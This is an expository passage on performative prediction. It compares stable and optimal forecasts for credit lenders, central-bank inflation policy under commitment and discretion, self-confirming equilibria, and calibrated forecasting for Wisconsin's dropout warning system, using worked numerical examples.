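They illustrated this with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in their records within two weeks, which they treated as a reaction to a model that assigns job training. With 95 percent confidence, the retrained model's loss in the whole population would exceed its loss in the sample by no more than 0.30. Ordinary sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this, and the reactions of 3 percent of the sample accounted for the other 0.29. A forecaster who gives everyone a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. A guarantee this loose has little practical use, but the actual difference could be far smaller because the proof allows for almost any kind of reaction.

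Rodemann and colleagues found that the model fitted before anyone reacts has the tightest guarantee. Data from later rounds still help the lender estimate how many people will react when it deploys the model everywhere.

### The gap between the stable and the optimal forecast

Suppose that retraining has converged. To see whether the lender could do better, consider a group of applicants with identical records. The lender announces a probability p that they will repay, and it charges them less interest when p is higher, which makes repayment easier. Let the share who repay be

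R(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7).

The stable forecast is 0.70, because if the lender announces that 70 percent will repay, 70 percent do. A lender that starts at 0.50 and retrains will announce 0.66, then 0.692, then 0.698.

As in the farm market, the performative risk under squared loss is the squared gap plus the variance:

PR(p) = (R(p) − p)² + R(p)(1 − R(p)) = 0.56 − 0.92p + 0.6p².

The loss is lowest at p = 0.767. It falls from 0.210 to 0.207, even though the true probability is then 0.713 and the forecast is more than five points too high. The forecast error adds 0.003 to the loss, but the variance falls by more than 0.005, from 0.210 to 0.2045, because an outcome that happens 71.3 percent of the time is a little more predictable than one that happens 70 percent of the time.

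These borrowers benefit from the lender's exaggeration because they pay less interest, but weaker borrowers pay more. For a group with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3), the stable forecast is 0.30 and the optimal one is 0.233. With the optimal forecast, the lender understates their chance of repayment and charges them more interest, so 28.7 percent repay instead of 30 percent. Because the lender measures loss by squared error, the optimal forecast in both groups pushes the repayment rate away from one half, where repayment is hardest to predict. A lender that measured its loss by the number of unpaid loans would have no reason to push weak borrowers' repayment rate further down.

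Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the two kinds of model can be. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Then

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The argument splits performative risk into learning and steering. Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Its performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so steering must lower its loss by at least that much. But switching to the optimal model shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the limit d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

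For the group that repays 70 percent of the time, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2. The two forecasts can therefore be at most 0.2 apart, and they are actually 0.067 apart. The limit is small here, but it allows a large gap when the response is strong. If the slope of R is 0.6 instead of 0.2, retraining still converges to 0.70, since 0.6 is below γ/β = 1. But the performative risk no longer has a minimum inside the range of forecasts, and the lender does best to announce that everyone will repay. Then 88 percent do, and the loss is 0.12, compared with 0.21 at the forecast of 0.70.

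Convergence therefore doesn't imply that the stable model is nearly optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite this theorem when they say that the stable and optimal models coincide under certain conditions, but the theorem only limits how far apart they can be. They also point out that the two models can be far apart even for simple distribution maps, in which case retraining is the wrong method for a lender that wants the lowest loss.

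### Individual forecasts and features that people can change

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name three differences between performative prediction and the setting economists studied in the 1950s. In performative prediction, forecasts concern individuals instead of the whole economy, can influence people's features as well as their outcomes, and come from a limited class of models.

If a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it is about, the lender can choose the best forecast for each type of applicant separately, such as 0.767 for the stronger borrowers above and 0.233 for the weaker ones. To do this, it must know how each type would respond to different forecasts. Data from a single deployed model don't show this, because everyone with the same record received the same forecast, so the lender cannot tell how much of their behavior was due to the record and how much to the forecast.

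The lender can no longer treat applicants one at a time when they change their features, because what a feature means then depends on how the model uses it. Suppose that one feature would measure creditworthiness exactly if nobody tampered with it, and that the lender multiplies this feature by a weight w to get its prediction. Measure both creditworthiness and the feature in standard deviations from their averages. Applicants raise the feature in proportion to w, but some find this easier than others, for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness. The lender can subtract the average increase. If the differences between applicants have a standard deviation of w, its performative risk is

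PR(w) = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving a useful signal too little weight. The second is the error from tampering, which grows quickly with w because a higher weight causes more tampering and also increases the effect of each bit of tampering.

A lender that retrains will settle at a weight of 0.68, with a loss of 0.318. The optimal weight is 0.59, with a loss of 0.289. The lower weight gives applicants less reason to tamper with the feature, so the feature becomes more informative. But if the lender then refitted its model to the cleaner data, it would raise the weight to 0.74, and the tampering would return. Perdomo and colleagues showed that in games of this kind, the performatively optimal model is the lender's Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the best choice for a player who moves first and allows for how the others will respond.

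### Limited models and restricted perceptions

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster could predict correctly in private and asked whether she could still do so in public. A machine-learning model may be unable to predict correctly even in private, because no model in its class describes the world accurately.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants own their homes. The lender knows which ones, but its model has no term for home ownership and gives everyone the same repayment forecast. If it announces 0.70, 90 percent of owners and 50 percent of renters repay, and each additional point in the forecast raises both figures by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 0.70, which is correct on average but wrong for every applicant, with a loss of 0.210. If the lender adds the missing term and retrains, the stable forecasts become 0.95 for owners and 0.45 for renters, and the loss falls to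 0.148. But as long as the lender compares its model only with others that leave out home ownership, it will never find one that fits its data better.

This is a restricted perceptions equilibrium, which Moll suggested for households that cannot forecast a whole economy. Under rational expectations, the lender would use all the information it has, including who owns a home.

*From Self-Fulfilling Mistakes to Behavioral Learning Equilibria* (Hommes, 2017) describes how hard such a mistake can be to detect. In a cobweb market, people forecast each price from the previous one, using a straight-line rule with two numbers, the average price and how strongly a high or low price carries over to the next period. They are in equilibrium when both numbers match the prices their forecasts produce. When supply always rises with the price, the only such equilibrium is the rational expectations price.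 But in some markets supply falls again at high prices. In one fishery model, higher prices lead to more fishing, which depletes the stock and eventually reduces the catch.

In a simulation of this fishery, the two numbers settled at about 5,400 for the average and −0.87 for the carry-over. Prices never settled, and followed a chaotic rule, which produces irregular movements even without chance, plus a little added noise. People's forecast errors showed no pattern that a straight-line rule could exploit, and a standard statistical test did not reject their belief that prices followed such a rule with random shocks. A forecaster who considered curved rules could have predicted better.

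In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo proposed a general version of this idea, which they called Berk–Nash equilibrium. It is named partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who had studied what people come to believe when every model they consider is wrong. In this equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given her beliefs. Of the models she considers, she gives weight only to those closest to the outcomes that everyone's actions produce. The closest models are those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

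The lender's logistic regression minimizes the logarithmic loss, which for fixed data equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus an amount that doesn't depend on the model. A performatively stable logistic regression with no penalty on large weights therefore satisfies Esponda and Pouzo's condition on beliefs.

The two ideas differ in how they treat actions. A player in a Berk–Nash equilibrium may have beliefs, right or wrong, about how her action affects the outcome, and she takes them into account when she acts. A lender that retrains ignores its own effect on the data. Its rule for turning forecasts into interest rates is part of the distribution map, and the definition of stability doesn't require that rule to be a good one.

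Stable and optimal models can differ even when the class of models is not limited. The lender could announce any probability for the applicants with identical records, and its stable and optimal forecasts still differed. The limited class, to which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the difference, is therefore only one source of it.

### When the two coincide

The stable and optimal models are the same if forecasts have no effect on the data. A stable model is also optimal if it makes no errors, as in the 1954 examples.

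When some error is unavoidable and the forecaster can announce any number, whether a fixed point is optimal under squared loss depends on how the forecast affects the variance of the outcome. At a fixed point, the forecast equals the true average, and moving it very slightly away from that average adds almost nothing to the loss. If the variance has a nonzero slope there, a small move in the direction that lowers it reduces the total loss. A fixed point in the interior of the range can therefore be optimal only if the slope of the variance is zero there.

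The farm market with constant variance meets this condition everywhere. For a yes-or-no outcome that responds to the forecast, the variance is flat only where the probability of a yes is one half. If R(p) = 0.5 + 0.2(p − 0.5), 0.50 is both the stable and the optimal forecast. But a stable forecast can meet the condition without being optimal. If the slope is 0.6 instead of 0.2, 0.50 is still stable but has the highest loss of any forecast.

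The two can also coincide when the class of models is limited. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several forecasters who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they are trying to predict. Each uses a linear model with non-negative weights that add up to one. The forecasts shift the outcome but leave the features and the noise unchanged. With a single forecaster whose influence is λ, the outcome is

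y = (θ₀ − λθ)·x + noise,

and the forecast is θ·x, so the error is (θ₀ − (1 + λ)θ)·x + noise. A forecaster who holds the data fixed and one who counts her influence see different slopes when they consider changing θ, but one slope is always 1 + λ times the other. Both therefore stop at the same model. Piliouras and Yu proved that stable and optimal models also coincide when there are several forecasters, if optimality means the lowest total loss for the group.

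The forecasters may still fail to find this model. In each round they adjust their weights in the direction that would have reduced their latest errors, by an amount that depends on a fixed learning rate. If the learning rates are low enough relative to the forecasters' combined influence, they converge to the stable and optimal model. But for any fixed learning rate, there are markets with only two features in which the forecasts become chaotic once the combined influence is large enough. Each new forecaster adds to that influence, so a market that a few funds with low learning rates could learn to predict may become unpredictable when many more join, even if no fund changes how it learns.

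## A central bank and expected inflation: optimality as commitment

The agricultural office influenced people by publishing forecasts, and the lender by giving them scores. A central bank influences people through the policy they expect from it. In the 1970s, economists worked out how a stable choice differs from an optimal one for central banks, more than forty years before machine learning researchers did the same for predictive models.

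Suppose that the bank sets the inflation rate, π, each year. Before it does, workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation rate they expect, πᵉ. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor turns out cheaper than firms had planned for, and they hire more people. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. When inflation is as expected, unemployment is at what economists call its natural rate, and the bank would like it to be 4 points lower. The bank therefore wants to minimize

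loss = π² + 0.5(π − πᵉ − 4)².

The first term penalizes inflation, and the second penalizes unemployment above the bank's target. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analyzed a problem of this kind in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, which helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize. Barro and Gordon (1981) developed it further in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*. They explained that a well-meaning bank might aim for unemployment below the natural rate because income taxes and unemployment benefits can keep employment below its efficient level.

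### Two policies that people expect correctly

If the bank takes expectations as given, it minimizes its loss by setting inflation at π = (πᵉ + 4)/3. People who understand this will not expect zero inflation, because the bank would choose 1.33 percent if they did. The only expectation that comes true is 2 percent, and the bank's loss is then 4 + 8 = 12.

Now suppose the bank can commit to an inflation rate before people form their expectations. It knows people will expect that rate, so there will be no surprise, and its loss will be π² + 8. The best rate is zero, with a loss of 8. Unemployment is the same as it was with 2 percent inflation.

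| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment above target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank takes expectations as given | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| The bank commits beforehand | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| The bank breaks a promise of zero inflation | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| The bank cuts inflation to zero without warning | 2 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

Expectations are rational in the first two rows. They would also be rational if the bank bound itself to 5 percent, since people would expect 5 percent and be right. Having rational expectations therefore does not distinguish the stable policy from the optimal one. The two differ in whether the bank counts its own effect on expectations when it chooses.

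The 2 percent outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. The zero percent outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, like the lender's best choice when it allows for how applicants will respond. Economists call the policy in the first case discretion and the policy in the second commitment. QuantEcon's *The Credibility Problem* explains that the two differ only in whether the government or the public moves first.

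To put this in the terms of performative prediction, let the bank's policy be the model, and let the economy, including people's expectations, be the data. If φ is the policy that people have come to expect, the loss from a policy π is

Risk(π, D(φ)) = π² + 0.5(π − φ − 4)².

The performatively stable policy is 2 percent and the performatively optimal one is zero. In the farm market, expectations were rational only at the stable forecast. Here they are rational at every policy, because people come to expect whatever policy the bank adopts, and the distribution map includes this response.

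The split into learning and steering shows why a bank at 2 percent inflation sees no reason to change. With expectations fixed at 2 percent, cutting inflation to zero raises the loss from 12 to 18. Once people expect zero inflation, the loss falls by 10, to 8. A bank that takes expectations as given ignores this steering effect.

Kydland and Prescott derived the general condition for the two policies to coincide. Either the policy must have no effect on people's earlier decisions, or a small change in those decisions must have no effect on the loss. Neither is true at 2 percent inflation, because a small rise in expected inflation raises the bank's loss at a rate of 4 per percentage point. But if the bank aimed for the natural rate of unemployment, the 4 in its loss function would be replaced by zero, and it would choose zero inflation with or without a commitment. *The conquest of American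 inflation* (Sargent and Söderström, 2000) therefore calls the bank's wish for lower unemployment crucial to the result.

### The temptation to break a promise

A bank that has persuaded people to expect zero inflation can lower its loss from 8 to 5.33 by choosing 1.33 percent inflation instead. Its zero-inflation plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan was best when the bank made it but is no longer best when the bank has to carry it out.

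Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both.

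The government in this example wants what its citizens want, and it is neither shortsighted nor mistaken. Its problem is that by the time it decides, people have already acted on what they expected it to do. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended simple policy rules that are hard to change quickly. For instance, they suggested that the US Congress could legislate monetary rules that take effect only after two years.

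Reputation might take the place of such a law. Suppose people will expect 2 percent inflation forever after if the bank breaks its promise of zero inflation. Breaking the promise lowers the bank's loss by 2.67 this year and raises it by 4 in every later year. The bank will keep its promise if it gives each year's loss at least 40 percent of the weight it gives the previous year's. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out an equilibrium of this kind in which inflation lies between the discretionary rate and the rate under the ideal rule. It is closer to the discretionary rate when the bank cares less about the future.

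But the same reasoning can support many other inflation rates, including some above 2 percent. Sargent and Söderström conclude that reputation is a weak foundation for low inflation, since the theory doesn't determine which of these equilibria will occur.

### Repeated re-optimization and the Lucas critique

Suppose people expect zero inflation in the first year, and in each later year expect inflation to equal the previous year's. A bank that re-optimizes every year will choose 1.33 percent, then 1.78, then 1.93, approaching 2 percent. Each year's choice closes two-thirds of the remaining gap to 2 percent.

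Retraining would follow this same path. The bank's loss has curvature γ = 3, its slope changes by β = 1 for each point of expected inflation, and expectations move one for one with policy, so ε = 1. By the retraining theorem, each round leaves at most εβ/γ, or one-third, of the previous distance to the stable policy, and here it leaves exactly one-third. The loss falls from 8 to 5.33 in the first year, then rises to 9.48 and 11.13 and approaches 12. From the second year on, the bank is worse off than if it had left inflation at zero.

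Kydland and Prescott found a similar pattern when they simulated a government that uses a tax credit to stabilize business investment. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government picks the best tax-credit policy assuming this behavior will stay the same. Firms then adjust to the new policy, the estimates go out of date, and the economists estimate again. The process usually converged, but Kydland and Prescott always found another simple rule that worked better than the policy it converged to. In one example, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, until it did much worse than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the process never settled, and each round made the economy fluctuate more.

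Robert Lucas had described the underlying mistake in 1976. Economists at the time would fit a model to past data and then use it to compare policies, as if people would behave the same way under each. Suppose that they have data from years when people expected no inflation. In those years,

excess unemployment = 4 − inflation,

where excess unemployment is the amount above the bank's target. It seems that 4 percent inflation would eliminate the excess. But if the bank adopts that policy, people will come to expect 4 percent, the 4 in the equation will become an 8, and the excess will still be 4 points.

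The Lucas critique amounts to the claim that the distribution map is not constant. To compare two policies, a government needs the loss of each policy θ on the data that θ would produce, Risk(θ, D(θ)). A model fitted under the current policy φ gives Risk(θ, D(φ)) instead. Lucas concluded that comparisons made this way are "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period", as Sargent and Söderström quote him.

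Lucas proposed that economists use theory instead. If they can model the decisions people face, they can calculate how people would respond to a policy no government has tried. Sargent (2008) describes the objection in similar terms, saying that the older methods assumed the public followed rules of behavior that were not its best responses to the government's policy. Lucas's remedy would give the bank the whole distribution map, but only if the theory of people's decisions is right.

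### Self-confirming beliefs about inflation

A government that ignores Lucas's warning may never find evidence against its model. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes when all players do this. She may still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently, because she never sees it.

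Thomas Sargent used this idea in a 1999 book on American inflation, which Sargent and Söderström summarize. The government in his book does not realize that expectations matter. It fits a Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment, to past data, then chooses the inflation rate that would be best if that relationship were fixed.

Suppose that our bank has aimed for 2 percent inflation for years and everybody expects 2 percent. Its control is imperfect, so inflation varies slightly around 2 percent, and each small surprise moves unemployment by the same amount in the opposite direction. The line that best fits these data is

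excess unemployment = 6 − inflation.

According to this line, zero inflation would leave unemployment 6 points above target, for a loss of 18, compared with 12 at the present rate. The bank therefore stays at 2 percent and keeps producing data that fit the line, so the line is performatively stable. The line fits everything that happens while the bank aims for 2 percent, but it is wrong about a lasting policy of zero inflation, which would leave unemployment only 4 points above target. By contrast, the model with no term for home ownership, which was also stable, was wrong about the lender's actual applicants.

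Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, call this an experimentation trap. The government would discover that lasting changes in inflation do not affect unemployment only if it tried a wide enough range of inflation rates, and its own model implies that it should not.

American inflation was low around 1960, rose sharply in the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker headed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Repeated re-optimization can explain the rise but not the fall, since it moves inflation toward the self-confirming rate and keeps it there. In Sargent's explanation of the fall, the government suspects that the Phillips curve changes over time, so it gives recent data more weight than old data. Chance events can then push its estimates far from equilibrium.

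For example, inflation might by chance be unexpectedly high in several years when unemployment is also unexpectedly high. The bank will then estimate a weaker trade-off and aim for lower inflation. People understand what the bank is doing and expect lower inflation, so unemployment does not rise. The new data show lower inflation with no more unemployment than before, so the bank estimates an even weaker trade-off and cuts inflation again. This continues until inflation is close to zero.

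A run of the opposite shocks makes the trade-off look stronger, so the bank raises inflation. But people come to expect this as well, and the new data show higher inflation without lower unemployment. The estimated trade-off weakens, and the bank lowers inflation again. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture on the 2002 paper, calculates that in a simple version of the model, the bank's beliefs take about 25 times as long to move a given distance toward higher inflation as toward lower inflation.

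QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* simulates a richer version, in which the self-confirming inflation rate is 5 percent. When the government gave all past data equal weight, inflation stayed near 5 percent for 1,000 periods. When it discounted older data by 2.5 percent per period, inflation repeatedly fell close to zero. It averaged 1.4 percent and was below 2 percent about three-quarters of the time.

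These escapes do not last in Sargent's model. After inflation has stayed near zero for a long time, the government's data again consist mostly of small surprises around a steady rate, which show the short-run trade-off. The government tries to exploit that trade-off, and inflation climbs back. According to QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles*, whether inflation returns depends on the government's initial assumptions about how the Phillips curve changes. In some earlier simulations by other economists, inflation fell and then stayed low.

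The historical evidence for this account is mixed. When Sargent fitted two versions of the model to American data, the first missed even the rise in inflation up to 1970. The second followed part of the rise in the 1970s but predicted too little inflation for the next 15 years. In the account's favor, a government using the second version would have concluded that it should lower inflation when inflation began to climb in the late 1970s, and one using the first would have concluded this even earlier. The data that governments had could therefore have led them to Volcker's policy without a correct theory. Sargent and Söderström nevertheless hope that this account is wrong, since a government that arrived at low inflation this way would eventually abandon it.

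*Why Inflation Rose and Fell* gives a rival account, in which inflation is low in the self-confirming equilibrium and the period of high inflation was a departure from it. Inflation rose because policymakers underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment and how long inflation would persist. This model fits the postwar data well. If it is right, learning returned the United States to its stable point in the 1980s, whereas in Sargent's account learning moved the country away from it.

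QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* applies the same cycle of estimating and optimizing to the Federal Reserve's slow response to inflation in the 2020s. The Fed had concluded from earlier data that inflation fades quickly and responds little to unemployment, so the surge looked temporary and reducing it seemed to require a large rise in unemployment. The Fed also overestimated the economy's unused capacity.

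### An expert who chooses which model the data confirm

So far the government has fitted its own model. Saint-Paul (2012), in *Some Properties of Autocoherent Models*, considers an expert who supplies the model that people use to form their expectations. He calls a model autocoherent if the data confirm it once people believe it.

Let v be the true parameters of the economy and m the parameters in the expert's model. Let M(v, m) be the averages, variances and other statistics that people observe when the truth is v and they believe m. The model is autocoherent if

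M(v, m) = M(m, m).

The left side is what people will observe, and the right side is what they would observe if the model were true. The true model always passes this test, since the two sides are identical when m = v. If people observe enough statistics relative to the number of parameters, it will probably be the only model that passes. Otherwise there is usually a continuous range of autocoherent models, and the expert can choose any of them that people find plausible.

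For example, suppose the expert gives the bank and the public values for N, the excess unemployment when inflation is as expected, and s, the fall in unemployment caused by each point of surprise inflation. The true values are 4 and 1. A bank that believes the expert and takes expectations as given will set inflation at 0.5sN percent. Suppose also that the bank controls inflation perfectly, so there are never any surprises.

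Unemployment will then be 4 points above target whatever the expert says, so she has to report N truthfully. But she can report any s. If she says 1, inflation will be 2 percent, and if she says 2, it will be 4 percent. If she says 0, meaning that surprise inflation has no effect, the bank will see no reason to create any, and inflation will be zero. In each case, inflation and unemployment will be exactly what her model predicts. The false model with s = 0 gives a loss of 8, whereas the true model gives 12.

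Saint-Paul proved that the expert must reveal a parameter's true value if the data would determine that value in every equilibrium that an autocoherent and plausible model could produce. The condition covers all these equilibria, not just the present one, because a different model would lead people to behave differently and so produce different data. In the example, the data determine N in every equilibrium but never determine s. If the bank's control were slightly imperfect, small surprises would allow the data to determine s as well, and the expert would have to report 1.

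The condition also assumes that whoever checks the model knows what people believe and allows that those beliefs may be wrong. An economist who instead assumes that people believe the true model may find that only one parameter value fits the data, and that value can be wrong.

Saint-Paul's theorem shows what an expert can get away with, but not which model she will choose. He addressed that question in two companion papers about experts who pursue their own agendas. He predicted, for example, that an expert's ideology may influence her estimate of how much government spending stimulates the economy.

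### Where the analogy with prediction strains

A lender that retrains and a bank that acts with discretion both end up at a stable point, but for different reasons. The lender moves first but ignores its effect on applicants, so it can improve by learning how they respond. Once it has found the optimal model, it needs a way to bind itself only to stop itself from retraining. The bank may know exactly how people form expectations and still end up at 2 percent, because they have formed them before it acts, so it needs a way to bind itself in order to improve.

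The central bank and the predictor also minimize different losses. Barro and Gordon assume that the bank's loss reflects what the public wants, so the optimal policy is better for the public than the stable one. A predictor's loss is only its own forecast error, and reducing that error doesn't necessarily help anyone else.

Suppose that a forecaster publishes an inflation forecast, f, that everybody believes, and that the bank then sets inflation at (f + 4)/3. Only a forecast of 2 percent comes true, so it is performatively stable and, for a forecaster who cares only about accuracy, also performatively optimal. The public's loss is then 12. If the forecaster announced zero instead, inflation would be 1.33 percent and the public's loss that year would be 5.33, but her forecast would be wrong by 1.33 points.

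## A school that acts on a cut-off score: accurate forecasts with the worst loss

A school that acts on a cut-off score responds to forecasts in jumps, whereas most of the response functions so far have been smooth. Farmers, for example, planted a little more if the price forecast rose a little. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 features to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating on time, then used fixed cut-offs to sort students into low, moderate and high risk. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk students first, so a tiny difference in score could decide whether a student got extra help.

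Suppose that among students with identical records, 73 percent graduate without extra help and 78 percent graduate with it. The school helps everyone whose announced chance is 75 percent or less, so

R(p) = 0.78 if p ≤ 0.75, and R(p) = 0.73 if p > 0.75.

If the department announces 73 percent, the students get help and 78 percent graduate. If it announces 78 percent, they get no help and 73 percent graduate. No forecast comes true, because R lacks the continuity that the 1954 proof requires.

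Whether Wisconsin's cut-offs caused such a jump is uncertain. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students just on either side of a cut-off, who should otherwise be much alike. It estimated that a higher risk category raised the chance of graduating by 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 percent. The result may be weak because schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a score into useful help. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a jump, but its data don't support that claim.

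Economists found a similar failure in the 1970s, in models that use the term "rational expectations equilibrium" in a second sense. Traders in these models know different things, and each can infer some of what the others know from the price. An equilibrium is a rule that assigns a price to each state of the world, such that the market clears at that price after all traders have drawn the right conclusions from it. Kreps (1977), in *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria*, showed that such a rule may not exist.

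For example, suppose that only some traders know whether the state is A or B. If the uninformed traders can't tell which state it is, the price is 12 dollars in A and 8 dollars in B. If they can tell, their trades offset those of the informed traders, and the price is 10 dollars in both states. But the uninformed traders can infer the state whenever the two prices differ, and their trades would then make the prices equal. Equal prices would hide the state again, so the prices would go back to 12 and 8 dollars. The response jumps because a one-cent difference between the prices reveals the state as fully as a four-dollar difference.

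Roy Radner showed in 1979 that such failures are rare when traders can receive only finitely many different signals. For example, if the prices with full information were 10 dollars and 10.01 dollars, traders could infer the state from the price, and an equilibrium would exist. The school's problem is harder to remove, because it remains as long as the cut-off lies between the graduation rates with and without help.

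### Forecasting at random

The department can get around the jump by randomizing. It announces 75 percent to a random 40 percent of these students and slightly more than 75 percent to the others. The first group gets help and 78 percent of them graduate. The second group gets none and 73 percent graduate. Overall, 75 percent graduate, which matches the average forecast.

The department would have to know R to find this mixture. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows how a forecaster who doesn't know R can learn to make accurate random forecasts, using a stricter standard of accuracy than a correct average. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 70 percent of the cases to which she gives a probability of 70 percent, and likewise for every other probability she announces. She is multicalibrated if this also holds within each group on a list, such as girls or students at rural schools.

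Perdomo writes the requirement as a set of tests. Let x be a student's record, p the forecast, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated, with error ε, if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a set C,

where the average is over the data that the predictor itself causes. Each test c is a way of weighting the cases. If c is always 1, the test checks only that the average forecast equals the average outcome, which is what the 1954 papers asked for. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, it checks the average for girls. If c = p, it gives more weight to high forecasts.

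The forecaster can pass such tests by using an algorithm called K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. When a new student arrives, K29 looks at the errors in earlier cases. For each forecast p that it might announce, it calculates

S(p) = the sum over earlier students of similarity × (outcome − forecast),

where the similarity is high if the earlier student had a similar record and received a forecast close to p. A positive S(p) means that forecasts in such cases have been too low. If S(1) is zero or positive, K29 announces 1. If S(0) is zero or negative, it announces 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and K29 searches for a p in between at which S(p) = 0.

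This choice keeps a new error from reinforcing the old ones. If past forecasts were too low and K29 announces 1, the outcome cannot be higher than the forecast, so the new error is either zero or in the opposite direction. If S(p) = 0, the past errors balance, so neither outcome reinforces them. The total error on any test therefore grows only as the square root of the number of students, and the average error shrinks toward zero.

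K29 requires no assumption about R, whereas the 1954 proof required R to be continuous. Only S has to be continuous, and the forecaster ensures this by choosing a measure of similarity that changes smoothly with p. The guarantee would hold even if an adversary picked each outcome after seeing the forecast, so it also holds when students and schools respond abruptly to small changes in the forecast.

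After n students, the forecaster has n forecasting rules, one from each round. Her final predictor picks one of these rules at random for each new student. Perdomo proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here |C| is the number of tests, and Regret(n) is the most the errors on any test can add up to over n rounds. For K29 and a finite set of continuous tests, Regret(n) is at most √(n|C|). The bound on the error therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n, as a poll's sampling error does. With ten tests and 65,000 students, about as many as in one Wisconsin grade, the bound is 0.05 at 95 percent confidence.

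K29 is too slow for a school in practice, because it uses each outcome before it makes the next forecast, and a middle school student's graduation is years away. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of models a forecaster must deploy to about d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the error. They also proved that when ε is small, no method can do much better against the worst response functions. A model with 40 parameters and an error of 0.001 would need roughly 280 deployments, ignoring constant factors. A social media platform that releases a few dozen models a year could manage that within a decade or so, but a school system could not.

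### Why accurate forecasts are stable

Perdomo also proved that a predictor that passes the right tests is performatively stable. Let h be a rival model that forecasts h(x) for a student with record x. On the data that the predictor causes, the rival's expected squared error exceeds the predictor's by

E[(p − h(x))²] + 2E[(p − h(x))(y − p)].

The first term cannot be negative. The second is twice the difference between the results of two tests, c = p and c = h(x), so it is close to zero if the predictor passes both. No rival can then do noticeably better on those data. If the predictor's error on the tests is at most ε, and the loss is half the squared error, the predictor is stable to within 2ε. The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that forecasts do not change people's features. That assumption is reasonable for a school that uses past records, but not for the lender whose applicants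 closed credit lines.

Stable mixtures also exist when features respond. Farina and Perdomo had shown this with no-regret algorithms, and their later paper gives a shorter argument for convex losses. It uses a game in which a forecaster picks a mixture of models and an opponent picks a single rival model. The opponent's payoff is the mixture's loss minus the rival's loss on the data that the mixture causes. If the opponent has to choose first, the forecaster can deploy the same model and tie. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she can also tie, or come as close as she likes, when she chooses first. A mixture is stable if no rival can beat it on the data it causes.

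Farina and Perdomo also showed that the forecaster doesn't need to randomize if the data respond smoothly, and no more strongly than the limit in the retraining theorem. In that case, averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture that their method finds gives a single stable model. Beyond that limit, finding a single stable model can be much harder than finding a stable mixture. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it may require exponentially many refits.

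### Almost the highest possible loss

Perdomo's counterexample shows how little this kind of accuracy guarantees. There are no features, and the probability of the event is

R(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and R(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

Every forecast is off by exactly one point, so none comes true. The forecaster therefore randomizes, announcing 0.5 half the time and 0.5 + α the other half, where α is tiny. Her average forecast equals the average outcome. On any test c, her error is 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)). If c is continuous, this error goes to zero as α shrinks.

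She passes every continuous test, but her expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and always announces one half. If she always announced 0, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and her loss would be 0.01. Her loss would also be 0.01 if she always announced 1. Perdomo describes the loss at one half as the maximum, although the exact maximum is slightly higher, 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51.

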